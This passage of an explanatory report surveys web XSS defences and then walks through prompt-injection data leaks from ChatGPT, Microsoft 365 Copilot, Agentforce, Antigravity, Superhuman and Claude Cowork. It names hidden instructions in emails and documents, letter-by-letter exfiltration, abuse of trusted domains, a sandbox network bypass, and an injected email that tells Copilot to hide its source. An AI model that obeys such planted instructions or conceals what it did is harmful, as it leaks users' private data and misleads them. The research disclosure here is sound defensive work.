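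- Some servers build a script on request and let whoever asks for it choose part of the code.
- Some host a programming library that carries out instructions it finds in the page's markup. An attacker can load the library from the trusted server and put the instructions in the page.
- Some return error messages, data files or users' uploads that a browser will accept as a script, even though nobody meant them to be one.

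None of these features is a security flaw in itself, so the server's owner usually has no reason to change it. The feature becomes a problem when another website adds the server to its allowlist. Of the 15 servers that policies allowlisted most often, 14 had a feature that an attacker could exploit, though two of those were exploitable only if the policy also allowed a page to run text as code.

Longer lists were more likely to include an unsafe server. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest had 512 entries. The researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts, though very short lists were still quite safe.

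A later version of CSP let websites trust a particular folder or file instead of a whole server, but this didn't reliably help either. To protect users' privacy, browsers stop checking the folder or file after a redirect, so an attacker could use a redirect on one trusted server to reach an unlisted file on another trusted server.

Lists can also go out of date. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 popular domains over time. They found that some lists that looked secure included expired or misspelled domains. An attacker who registers one becomes a trusted source.

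Google had trouble maintaining its own allowlist. In February 2015 it added a CSP to Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. It had to make five major changes to the policy that year as the application and the services it used changed. The list grew to 15 long addresses, and at least one still led to a script that an attacker could control.

### Nonces

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended that websites approve individual scripts and stop listing servers. To do this, a website uses a nonce, a random token that is different each time it sends a page:

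1. The server generates a new nonce for the response.
2. It includes the nonce in the page's CSP and in the tag of every script it wants to run.
3. The browser runs a script only if its nonce matches the one in the policy.

An attacker who inserts a script into the page can't predict the nonce, so the browser won't run the script, even if it comes from a server the website trusts for other purposes.

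The researchers also proposed an option called "strict-dynamic", which lets an approved script load other scripts. Without it, many applications would break, because their scripts routinely load more code without the nonce. Google Maps Activities already had nonces on its scripts, so the switch required no rewriting. By the time the study came out, Google had not needed to change the policy again.

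Nonces have gaps too. If an attacker can insert text inside an approved script, the browser will run it. With strict-dynamic, an attacker who controls the address an approved script loads more code from can make the script load code from any server, which a list of trusted servers might have prevented. Script nonces also can't stop attacks that don't use scripts, such as the image leak in AI chat products.

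Google now uses a list of trusted servers alongside its nonces, mainly to limit the damage if someone tampers with third-party code.

### Escaping and Trusted Types

If users don't need formatting, a website can avoid the difficulties of sanitizing by escaping their text. Escaping replaces the characters that HTML uses for markup with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. A script tag in a comment then appears on the page as text.

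Developers can forget to escape outside data, so many now use templates that escape it automatically. A template contains the page's fixed markup, with gaps for the data. A good template system also adjusts the escaping to each gap's position, because text in a paragraph and text in a web address need different treatment. Escaping disables all markup in the data, so it isn't suitable for an email or a chatbot's answer that needs formatting.

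Templates and nonces don't fully prevent DOM-based XSS, because the script that mishandles the attacker's text belongs to the page and has the right nonce. *Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021) notes that by 2021 DOM-based XSS made up more than half of the XSS that outside researchers reported to Google.

Google's answer was a browser feature called Trusted Types. Browsers have around 60 functions that can turn text into HTML or a script. Normally a page's code can pass any text to them. When a website turns on Trusted Types, the browser rejects plain text and accepts only special objects, which the code can create only through functions the developers have set aside. One of those functions might run the text through DOMPurify. Security reviewers can then concentrate on these functions and spend less time searching the rest of the application for mistakes.

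The browser doesn't check whether the functions work. Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz noted in *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting* that a developer could meet the browser's requirement with a function that approves everything, which wouldn't improve security. The researcher Michał Bentkowski gave PortSwigger, a web security company, a more likely example: "the policy might use an HTML sanitizer with a bypass".

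A website can avoid this weakness by not permitting any such functions. Its scripts then can't turn text into code through the functions that Trusted Types covers. This strict version, known as Perfect Types, is the clearest case of removing a capability. Jun Kokatsu, a Microsoft engineer, introduced it on Chromium's internal pages, such as its settings pages. This was fairly straightforward because the software behind those pages rarely needed the dangerous functions.

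Chrome has supported Trusted Types since version 83, released in 2020, and Safari since version 26. In April 2026, Can I use's *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation* still listed it as off by default in Firefox. Users of browsers without Trusted Types still get some of the benefit, because websites that have adopted it pass text through the same functions in those browsers too.

### The browsers' own sanitizer

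Some websites will always need to display formatted text from strangers, and browser makers have now built the Sanitizer API for them. A page hands untrusted HTML to the browser, which parses it, removes the dangerous parts and inserts the rest in one operation.

The Sanitizer API's setHTML() method deliberately doesn't return the cleaned HTML as text. Frederik Braun, who helped write the specification, explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that this is mainly because of mutation XSS. If a sanitizer returns text, the browser has to parse that text again, perhaps in a different part of the page where it has another meaning. With setHTML(), the browser parses the HTML only once, for the place where it will go.

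The browser also limits what developers can allow. MDN's *Element* notes that the method always removes scripts and certain other unsafe elements, even if the developer's settings permit them. This should prevent some of the mistakes that DOMPurify's many options make possible.

Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* describes Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, as the first browser to include the standardized version of the Sanitizer API. Chrome and Edge added it in version 146, according to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, but Safari didn't support it. The API's design removes a known cause of bypasses, but it is too new to tell whether XSS falls on the sites that adopt it.

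### Did XSS fall?

XSS used to be Google's most expensive kind of web flaw. In 2018 it accounted for more than a third of what the company paid outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, according to Bjarki's *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*.

Google's *Secure by Design* reports that the company has since cut XSS and similar flaws by more than a factor of ten. Hundreds of its applications now use a shared framework that automatically turns on escaping, nonces, Trusted Types and other protections. Over three years, outside researchers reported less than one XSS flaw a year across all of these applications combined.

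These numbers count only reported flaws, so unreported ones may remain. But Google had more applications than before and was offering larger rewards, both of which should have led to more reports. A drop this large is therefore good evidence that the applications became safer.

It is harder to tell which measure made the difference, because Google designed the framework's 21 protections to overlap. To succeed, a DOM-based attack would have to get past a check on the code before release, then the nonces, then Trusted Types.

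There is some separate evidence for Trusted Types. By mid-2021, Google had moved 130 services to it and had seen no DOM-based XSS in them. Kotowicz also reviewed DOM-based flaws that researchers had reported to Google and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. The rest came from sanitizer bugs, the design of the older AngularJS framework, and old code that Google had exempted from the new rules. Gmail and AppSheet adopted Trusted Types later, and Google's *A Deep Dive into JS Trusted Types Violations* (2025) reports no DOM-based XSS in either during the following year.

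Google's results may be hard to repeat elsewhere, because the company makes the most popular browser, writes much of its own software and has a security team that can change hundreds of applications at once. XSS remains common on the web as a whole, and Google notes that MITRE ranks it as the most serious software weakness.

### What the change cost

Adopting Trusted Types means finding every place where an application passes plain text to a dangerous function. At Google, most of these places were in shared libraries. Fixing a library helped every application that used it, so later migrations took much less work than the first few. After some pilot projects, the company moved more than 100 services to Trusted Types in parallel.

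Older and more unusual applications were harder. Gmail and AppSheet had a lot of code that didn't follow Google's standard practices, so the engineers couldn't use the company's usual tools. Facebook began with its smaller sites, and early tests on its main application turned up many scattered pieces of code that would need to change.

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, is one example of the work involved outside Google. In its nearly one million lines of code, an automated search found 108 places incompatible with Trusted Types. Developers could easily fix about 75% of them without creating any special functions. The editor's Markdown renderer did need one, because it has to turn text into HTML.

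## What happened after each fix to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot?

Researchers found another way to leak data after nearly every major fix to ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Some new leaks were in places the fix didn't cover, such as a different version of the app. Others got past the fix itself, often through a website or service the vendor trusted. All the published cases are demonstrations by researchers, and none describes a theft by a real attacker.

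In a display leak, the user's browser or app requests an address to show an answer. An AI agent, which can browse and use other services for the user, can also open an address itself, usually from the vendor's servers. The request can then happen without anything appearing on the user's screen, and a rule that the user's browser enforces, such as a CSP, can't block it.

### ChatGPT's url_safe check

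OpenAI released its first fix eight months after Rehberger reported the image leak in April 2023. He later recalled on Embrace The Red that OpenAI had no bug bounty program at the time, so he emailed the company and found "little traction or appetite to fix the problem". Meanwhile, OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins, web browsing, a tool for running code, and custom versions called GPTs. Rehberger thought each new feature increased the risk. The day before the fix came out, he could still demonstrate the leak on a volunteer, whose conversation details reached his server.

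The fix was a check called url_safe, which at first protected only the web version of ChatGPT. It worked like this:

1. An answer containing an image arrives in the user's browser.
2. The web app sends the image's address to an OpenAI server.
3. The server replies that the address is safe or unsafe.
4. The app requests the image only if the address is safe.

Every decision came from one place, so OpenAI could change the criteria at any time and look for signs of attacks in the requests. But the criteria were secret, and researchers could only guess them by trying different addresses, whereas anyone can read a website's CSP in their browser.

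Rehberger got a small amount of data out on the first day. As he described on Embrace The Red, he prepared a separate image address for each character and had ChatGPT spell a very short word by loading the images in turn. Nothing had to be added to the addresses, because the order of the requests revealed the word. The check rejected many of his addresses, so the method only partly worked. He suggested that OpenAI also limit the number of images in an answer.

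Several later attacks on ChatGPT used the same letter-by-letter method.

### The apps without the check

OpenAI did not fix the Mac app until September 2024, nine months after it had introduced the check on the web. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger showed that an outsider's text could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, a feature that carries information from one chat to the next. The Mac app would then keep sending the attacker everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered, including in later chats.

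As with the iPhone app, this was a gap in coverage, not evidence against the url_safe rule. The cause, which Rehberger had pointed out in December 2023, was that each app had to request the check, so OpenAI had to build it into each one separately. He recommended running the check on OpenAI's servers, where it would protect all the apps at once. He guessed that OpenAI had put it in the app so that answers could appear without delay. In 2025 he noticed that the check was no longer visible in the app.

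### Addresses that were already in the conversation

The security company Imperva worked out part of url_safe's rule by testing it. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that url_safe approved an address if the same text was already in what the user had supplied. The paper is undated but describes ChatGPT's memory as a recent feature. The rule made sense as a defence against the original attack, in which the model wrote private data into a new address.

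The check also searched the user's custom instructions, which are preferences that ChatGPT applies to every chat. An attacker who changed those instructions could get a set of addresses approved in advance, one for each character, and ChatGPT could then spell out a password by loading them in order. None of the addresses contained the password, so a check that looked at one address at a time couldn't detect the leak.

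Imperva had earlier found two XSS flaws in ChatGPT that could give an attacker this kind of access. The stolen login token would expire after about two and a half days, but the altered instructions would keep working.

The check also had a simpler flaw. It looked for matching text without confirming that the match was a complete address, so a shortened version of an approved address also passed. A stricter comparison would fix this but not the letter-by-letter leak, in which every address can be an exact match. That leak worked because the rule was based on the assumption that an address already in the conversation can't reveal anything new. This holds for a single address, but when there are many, the choice among them can reveal information.

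Imperva still thought OpenAI was moving in the right direction. It concluded that consistently stealing large amounts of data unnoticed had become "significantly harder".

### Trusted domains

Two other bypasses relied on domains that url_safe approved regardless of the conversation.

Rehberger reported the first to OpenAI in October 2024. One of the approved domains was windows.net, where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read the log of requests to it. An attacker could get ChatGPT to put private data in a windows.net address, then collect the data from the log. The rule was safe only if no one but a trustworthy organization could see requests to an approved domain, which isn't true when the domain's owner rents out space on it. Since the data could go directly into the address, the attacker didn't need to spell it out letter by letter.

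Some of the bypasses Rehberger had reported still worked in 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he used a malicious PDF to make ChatGPT send a user's recent chat history to his own storage account. The leak was more serious than in 2023 because ChatGPT now gave the model information from earlier chats. He had asked OpenAI for an update on the flaw several times over the previous month and received none. He recommended that OpenAI publish the list of approved domains and let business customers set their own.

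The security company Tenable reported the second bypass on 10 December 2024. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, the url_safe check always approved addresses on bing.com. But the links in Bing's search results are bing.com addresses that redirect visitors to the sites they clicked on, so any website in Bing's index had an address that url_safe would approve. The check examined only the initial address, and the rule depended on bing.com links staying on bing.com.

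Bing's links can't be altered, so Tenable couldn't add private data to one. Instead, it created a page for each letter and had ChatGPT spell out the data by loading the matching Bing links in sequence. The method combined the redirect with the weakness Imperva had described.

OpenAI acknowledged Tenable's report on the day it arrived. Tenable asked for an update six times between then and 4 March 2025, and its timeline records no substantive answer.

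Tenable also got around a safeguard that separated browsing from private data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) explains that ChatGPT often used another model to read web pages, and that this model had no access to the user's memories or conversation. An injection in a web page could control the browsing model but couldn't make it reveal that data. However, ChatGPT read the browsing model's answer as part of the conversation. Tenable's injection made the browsing model include a new instruction in its answer, and ChatGPT followed that instruction when the user sent another message.

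### The stronger check of 2025

OpenAI changed url_safe again in the summer of 2025. In April Tenable had reported a different problem: clicking a link could open ChatGPT and automatically submit an attacker's prompt. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI finished rolling out a fix on 30 April, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had improved the url_safe check and added protections against automatic submission.

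Rehberger dates a stronger version of url_safe to around August 2025. This version is the URL provenance check based on OpenAI's web crawler, and it also accepts any address the user typed. He reports that it stopped the attacks he had demonstrated at Black Hat and in his 2025 posts, and calls it "a significant improvement". An attacker could still leak small amounts of data letter by letter, using pages already in OpenAI's index. Rehberger suggested making this harder by preventing ChatGPT from opening the same address repeatedly in one session.

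It is unclear whether OpenAI has closed the Bing route. Tenable's advisory still reads "A solution has yet to be deployed", but the last entry in its timeline is from March 2025, so the page may be out of date. In *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it had found, but didn't list which. It also confirmed that several still worked in ChatGPT 5, and its demonstrations on that version included attacks using the url_safe bypass. Judging by how the stronger check works, it should block a Bing link that the crawler hasn't seen, unless OpenAI still makes an exception for Bing, but neither company's account confirms this.

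### ShadowLeak

All the ChatGPT leaks so far concerned display. ShadowLeak concerned an agent's own fetching, so protecting the images in an answer couldn't stop it.

The agent was Deep Research, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025. It browses the web or searches the user's connected accounts, and writes a detailed report. *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, from The Record, credits the attack to Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel, researchers at the security company Radware.

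Researchers sent an email with instructions in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. When the user asked Deep Research to work with their Gmail inbox, the agent read the email and followed the instructions. It then put private data from the inbox into a web address on the researchers' server and opened that address.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* emphasizes that the request came from OpenAI's cloud. The user saw no sign of it, and an employer monitoring its own network couldn't have detected it either.

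Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI confirmed on 3 September that it had resolved the flaw, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*.

### ZombieAgent

On 26 September, a little over three weeks after that confirmation, Babo reported a new attack called ZombieAgent. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had responded to earlier attacks by prohibiting ChatGPT from changing addresses. ChatGPT would open an address exactly as it found it but refuse to add anything to it, even if instructed to.

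Babo's email supplied a ready-made address for each character, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never changed an address. Rehberger had tried the same method on the first day of url_safe, almost two years earlier, but in Babo's attack the agent made the requests from OpenAI's servers. Babo also got a version to work with images in the user's browser, but he found it less reliable and easier to block.

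The ban on changing addresses had the same weakness as the conversation rule that Imperva tested. Both kept private data out of the text of an address, but the model could still convey the data by choosing which addresses to use. A better implementation of the rule wouldn't have helped, since ChatGPT was already following it correctly.

It is less clear how ZombieAgent fits with the stronger url_safe check, which Rehberger dates to the month before. That check requires OpenAI's crawler to have already seen an address, which is stricter than a ban on changing the address. Perhaps OpenAI had not yet applied the check to this kind of browsing, or its crawler had already visited Babo's pages. Rehberger considered incomplete adoption the final real-world risk of the new check, because some OpenAI developers might not know to use it.

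OpenAI also prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connected account, such as Gmail, to keep an attacker from planting lasting instructions. But Babo found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected account afterwards. An instruction from a shared file could therefore stay in memory and make ChatGPT return to the attacker's email every time the user wrote a message.

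Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

### Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat

Microsoft fixed its first leak faster than OpenAI did. Rehberger dates Bing Chat's new CSP to May 2023, the month after his report.

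Microsoft's next major recorded leak was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for the company's office software. This is a different product from Bing Chat, so the leak doesn't show that the Bing Chat fix failed. But it also used a CSP to control images, and it had access to much more private data, including a user's work emails, files and Teams chats.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported a display leak called EchoLeak. The attacker emailed someone at a company that used Copilot. The recipient didn't have to open the email. If they later asked Copilot a question that seemed related to it, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, followed the email's instructions and put private data in the address of an image. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the user only had to use Copilot normally.

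Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack got past three defences. The first was Microsoft's injection classifier, which let through an email that the researchers had worded as instructions to the human recipient, with no mention of AI. Ravia blamed this partly on a shortage of good examples for training such classifiers.

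The second defence removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Markdown has more than one way to write a link or an image, and Microsoft's filter recognized only the usual way of writing each. Like the classifier, the filter failed because there was a form it didn't recognize. Microsoft could correct the filter without changing the rule, which already covered every outside link.

The third defence, the CSP, allowed images from nearly 30 addresses, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers looked for a service on the list that would request another address on a visitor's behalf. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but the user had to accept an invitation first. Then they found one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the researchers' server.

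The policy was based on the assumption that data sent to a Microsoft service would stay with Microsoft. A better link filter would have blocked this attack earlier, but the assumption would still have been false.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft began work on repairs in the spring and deployed a fix on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The company published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the attack. The paper also describes changes that made the filters recognize more forms, removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before Copilot read it.

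EchoLeak might not have completely surprised Microsoft. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* notes that the general attack path had been public for almost a year.

### SearchLeak

The image policy that Aim Labs published in 2025 also allowed every address on bing.com. A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed a display leak that went through Bing.

The SearchLeak attack required one click on a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot search page (Taler, 2026). The link contained what looked like a search, but Copilot followed it as an instruction. It searched the user's mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image. Varonis had previously used a similar link against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that the technique also worked on the business version.

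Microsoft's sanitizer for this situation made any HTML in Copilot's answer appear as plain text, which would have kept the image from loading. But Copilot displays an answer as the model writes it, and the sanitizer ran only at the end, after the browser had already requested the image. Running the sanitizer earlier would have prevented the request without any change to what it could recognize.

The request still had to comply with the CSP, so Varonis sent it to Bing's image search, which fetches an image from a supplied address to analyse it. Bing's servers therefore contacted the attacker's server instead of the user's browser doing so. As with Teams in EchoLeak, the CSP controlled only the browser's first request.

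Taler wrote that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the link that became an instruction, the late sanitizer and the trusted Bing service. Fixing any one would have stopped it but left the others available for a different attack. He advised companies to sanitize AI output as it is displayed and to review the services on their CSPs that fetch user-supplied addresses.

Microsoft published its record of the flaw on 4 June 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, which accounts for the user having to click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) contrasted this medium score with Varonis's description of the flaw as critical. But STAR Labs' later listing, *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), gives a score of 7.5 and shows that Microsoft's separate severity label was also "Critical".

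### ReLeak

Aim Security became part of Cato Networks in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Aim's research team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. All three began with an email the user didn't have to open, and Microsoft's protections against injection stopped none of them.

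Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data got out:

- Copilot put private data in the address of an image. When the browser displayed the answer, Microsoft's Bing service fetched the address and passed the data to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved an office document or PDF that contained a link with private data in it. One of Microsoft's background services later processed the file and sent the data out.
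- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly. The code ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction.

Only the image attack leaked data through the user's screen. In the file attack, a separate Microsoft service made the request after Copilot had finished, so neither the user's screen nor the agent's browsing was involved. The code attack was the closest to an agent making the request itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, so customers had reason to rely on it.

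Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November. It rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

The Bing attack is the closest to a repeat in Microsoft's record. Varonis had described a leak through Bing in June, and Cato reported another the same summer. The other two attacks used abilities that a rule about displayed images was not meant to control. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

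### The dates side by side

The table lists the next related leak after each case. Some of the later attacks used another feature or product, so not every leak listed is a bypass of the earlier fix.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Next related leak | Assumption that failed | What made the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT images | April 2023 | December 2023, web only | Letter-by-letter test, same day | Loading an image reveals nothing | Display |
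| ChatGPT Mac app | Date not given | September 2024 | Trusted storage, October 2024 | Every app applies the check | Display |
| Imperva's bypass | Undated | No date given | ZombieAgent, September 2025 | An address already in the conversation can't carry new data | Display |
| Rehberger's trusted storage | October 2024 | About August 2025 | ZombieAgent, September 2025 | Outsiders can't read a trusted domain's logs | Display |
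| Tenable's Bing links | 10 December 2024 | Unconfirmed | ZombieAgent, September 2025 | A Bing address leads to Bing | Display |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | ZombieAgent, September 2025 | Protecting the display is enough | Agent |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Web preview leak, November 2026 | An unchanged address can't carry data | Mainly agent |
| Bing Chat images | 8 April 2023 | May 2023 | EchoLeak, in another product | Loading an image reveals nothing | Display |
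| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | SearchLeak, June 2026 | The filter knows every form of link, and Teams keeps what it receives | Display |
| SearchLeak | Date not given | By June 2026 | ReLeak, summer 2026 | The sanitizer runs in time, and Bing keeps what it receives | Display |
| ReLeak, code | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | None listed | The sandbox has no network access | Agent's code |
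| ReLeak, files | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | None listed | Processing a saved file sends nothing out | Background service |
| ReLeak, images | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | None listed | Bing keeps what it receives | Display |

The web preview leak got past ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The fixes from late 2026 are only weeks old, so the lack of a later leak is not yet evidence that they work.

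### Evidence of real attacks

Microsoft acknowledged the EchoLeak flaw but said it had no evidence of exploitation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. STAR Labs lists Microsoft's status for SearchLeak as "Not Exploited". Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

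These statements are some evidence, because Microsoft runs the servers involved and can search its own records. Customers would find it much harder to check. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no clue about the source. In SearchLeak, the link led to a real Microsoft page and the user's browser contacted only Microsoft. A lack of customer complaints would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had used these attacks.

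There is less information about whether anyone exploited the ChatGPT leaks. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed ShadowLeak, but the accounts of the leaks don't include a statement from the company about exploitation. OpenAI would be in the best position to know, since ShadowLeak's requests came from the company's own cloud and url_safe gave it a record of the addresses that the apps checked.

The risk of real attacks was probably highest when a working bypass was public and the vendor hadn't fixed it. Microsoft had patched EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak before the researchers published the details, and OpenAI had done the same with ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. Tenable and Rehberger published their url_safe bypasses while they still worked, after months without a clear answer from OpenAI. Rehberger left his injection text out of the post and said he would release it once OpenAI fixed the flaw.

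## Why do lists of trusted destinations still leak?

A list of trusted destinations limits which servers a product may contact, but not what those servers do with the data they receive. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers published reports of leaks in four AI products that had such a list: Salesforce Agentforce, Google Antigravity, Superhuman and Claude Cowork. In each case the software correctly enforced its list and the data went to a listed address, so better code for checking addresses wouldn't have helped.

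### Trusted sites that store what strangers send

Superhuman is an email app with an AI assistant that can search and summarize the user's inbox. Its CSP kept the assistant's answers from loading images from unknown servers but allowed the address of Google Docs, which Google Forms also uses. Anyone can create a form, and a browser can submit a response just by requesting a suitable link.

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the security company PromptArmor exploited this. An email with hidden instructions made the assistant put the contents of other emails into the address of an image. The address belonged to a form the researchers had created, so when the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails as a response. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and didn't need to open the malicious email.

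Google Forms was working normally, since it is meant to collect answers from strangers. As in the 2016 study of CSPs, a harmless feature of one site became a weakness when another site added the first to its list of trusted destinations. Superhuman's rule was safe only if nothing at Google's address stored data where an outsider could read it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. More patches followed, the last on 11 January 2026, a day before the disclosure. PromptArmor doesn't say whether Superhuman removed Google's address from the list. Willison (2026) considers that entry the root cause in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

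A few months later PromptArmor used Google Forms again, against OpenAI's agent Codex. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* doesn't mention an allowlist, so the attack may not be another case of an allowlist failing. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had a similar problem with one of Anthropic's own services. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, and that code can contact only listed domains. The list has to include Anthropic's API, which lets programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. But the API also accepts file uploads, and it stores each file in the account whose key comes with the request.

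PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* came out in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. The researchers gave Cowork a document that contained hidden instructions and a key to their own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded one of the user's files to that account. Cowork's network check allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of trusted destinations.

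Rehberger reported this route to Anthropic in October 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he found it in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat product. Anthropic closed his report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days after the report, it acknowledged the mistake. He had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, but the route was still open when Cowork launched.

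*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first emphasized that users should monitor what the AI does, and then said it would update the virtual machine. The eventual fix resembles Rehberger's suggestion. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a proxy, a program that inspects network traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy lets a request through to the API only if it carries the token Anthropic issued to that machine, so a request with an outsider's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't put this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program.

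Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Permitting a domain permits everything anyone can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. The original proxy followed its rule exactly, so a more mature tool with the same rule would have let the files out too. Anthropic nevertheless presents the leak as a failure of custom software where more mature tools worked.

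### A listed domain that had expired

Salesforce Agentforce lets companies build AI agents that work with their customer records. Companies can also put a Salesforce form for potential customers on their websites, where anyone can fill it in. The security company Noma put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked an agent about the submission, the agent looked up other customers' details and put them in the address of an image.

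Salesforce's CSP blocked images from unlisted servers, but one of several domains on the list had expired, as Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) explains. The domain was available for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). Noma registered it, and customer data arrived in Noma's server logs.

A list identifies each trusted destination by its domain name, and the browser doesn't check whether the same organization still owns that domain. The entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it, so reviewing it then would not have revealed a problem. Roth and colleagues had found the same weakness in the CSPs of ordinary websites.

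Noma reported the flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its CSP. From 8 September it also enforced another allowlist, called Trusted URLs, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that, under Trusted URLs, Salesforce replaces every unlisted address in an answer with a placeholder before Agentforce's chat displays it. This covers ordinary links as well as images, so the user can't leak data by clicking a link to an unlisted site.

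The new list also needs maintenance, and customers must do much of it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* says that administrators must add every outside domain their agents use to avoid disruption. PromptArmor advises them not to use broad patterns that allow any site hosting user-generated content. That advice would help against leaks like the one through Google Forms, but each administrator has to recognize which sites it applies to.

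Itay Ravia, whose team at Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of it. He expected more such flaws in popular agents, partly because of "poor understanding of dependencies".

### A logging service on the default list

Google Antigravity is a code editor whose AI agents can open web pages in a browser. Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* explains that the browser opens only listed addresses unless the user approves another. Users can write their own list or start with Google's default one.

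In November 2025, PromptArmor found that the default list included webhook.site, a service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to it. Google may have included it because programmers use such services for testing. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a user asked the agent to follow a programming guide from the web. Hidden text in the guide made the agent collect code and login credentials from the user's project and open a webhook.site address that contained them.

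Superhuman might reasonably have overlooked that a survey tool shares an address with Google Docs. Webhook.site is a riskier entry because its main purpose is to show outsiders the requests they receive.

Google also kept a denylist of dangerous sites, which took precedence over the allowlist. The denylist evidently didn't block webhook.site, a legitimate service that an attacker can misuse. Adding a denylist of malicious sites to an allowlist doesn't help much against the misuse of legitimate ones.

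Google initially responded by disclosing the risk. Antigravity showed a warning about data leaks when users first opened it, and PromptArmor didn't report the flaw privately because Google had indicated that it already knew about such leaks. Willison notes that Google also listed leaks through the browser agent among its known issues and said it was working to fix them.

### Trusted services that redirect or fetch

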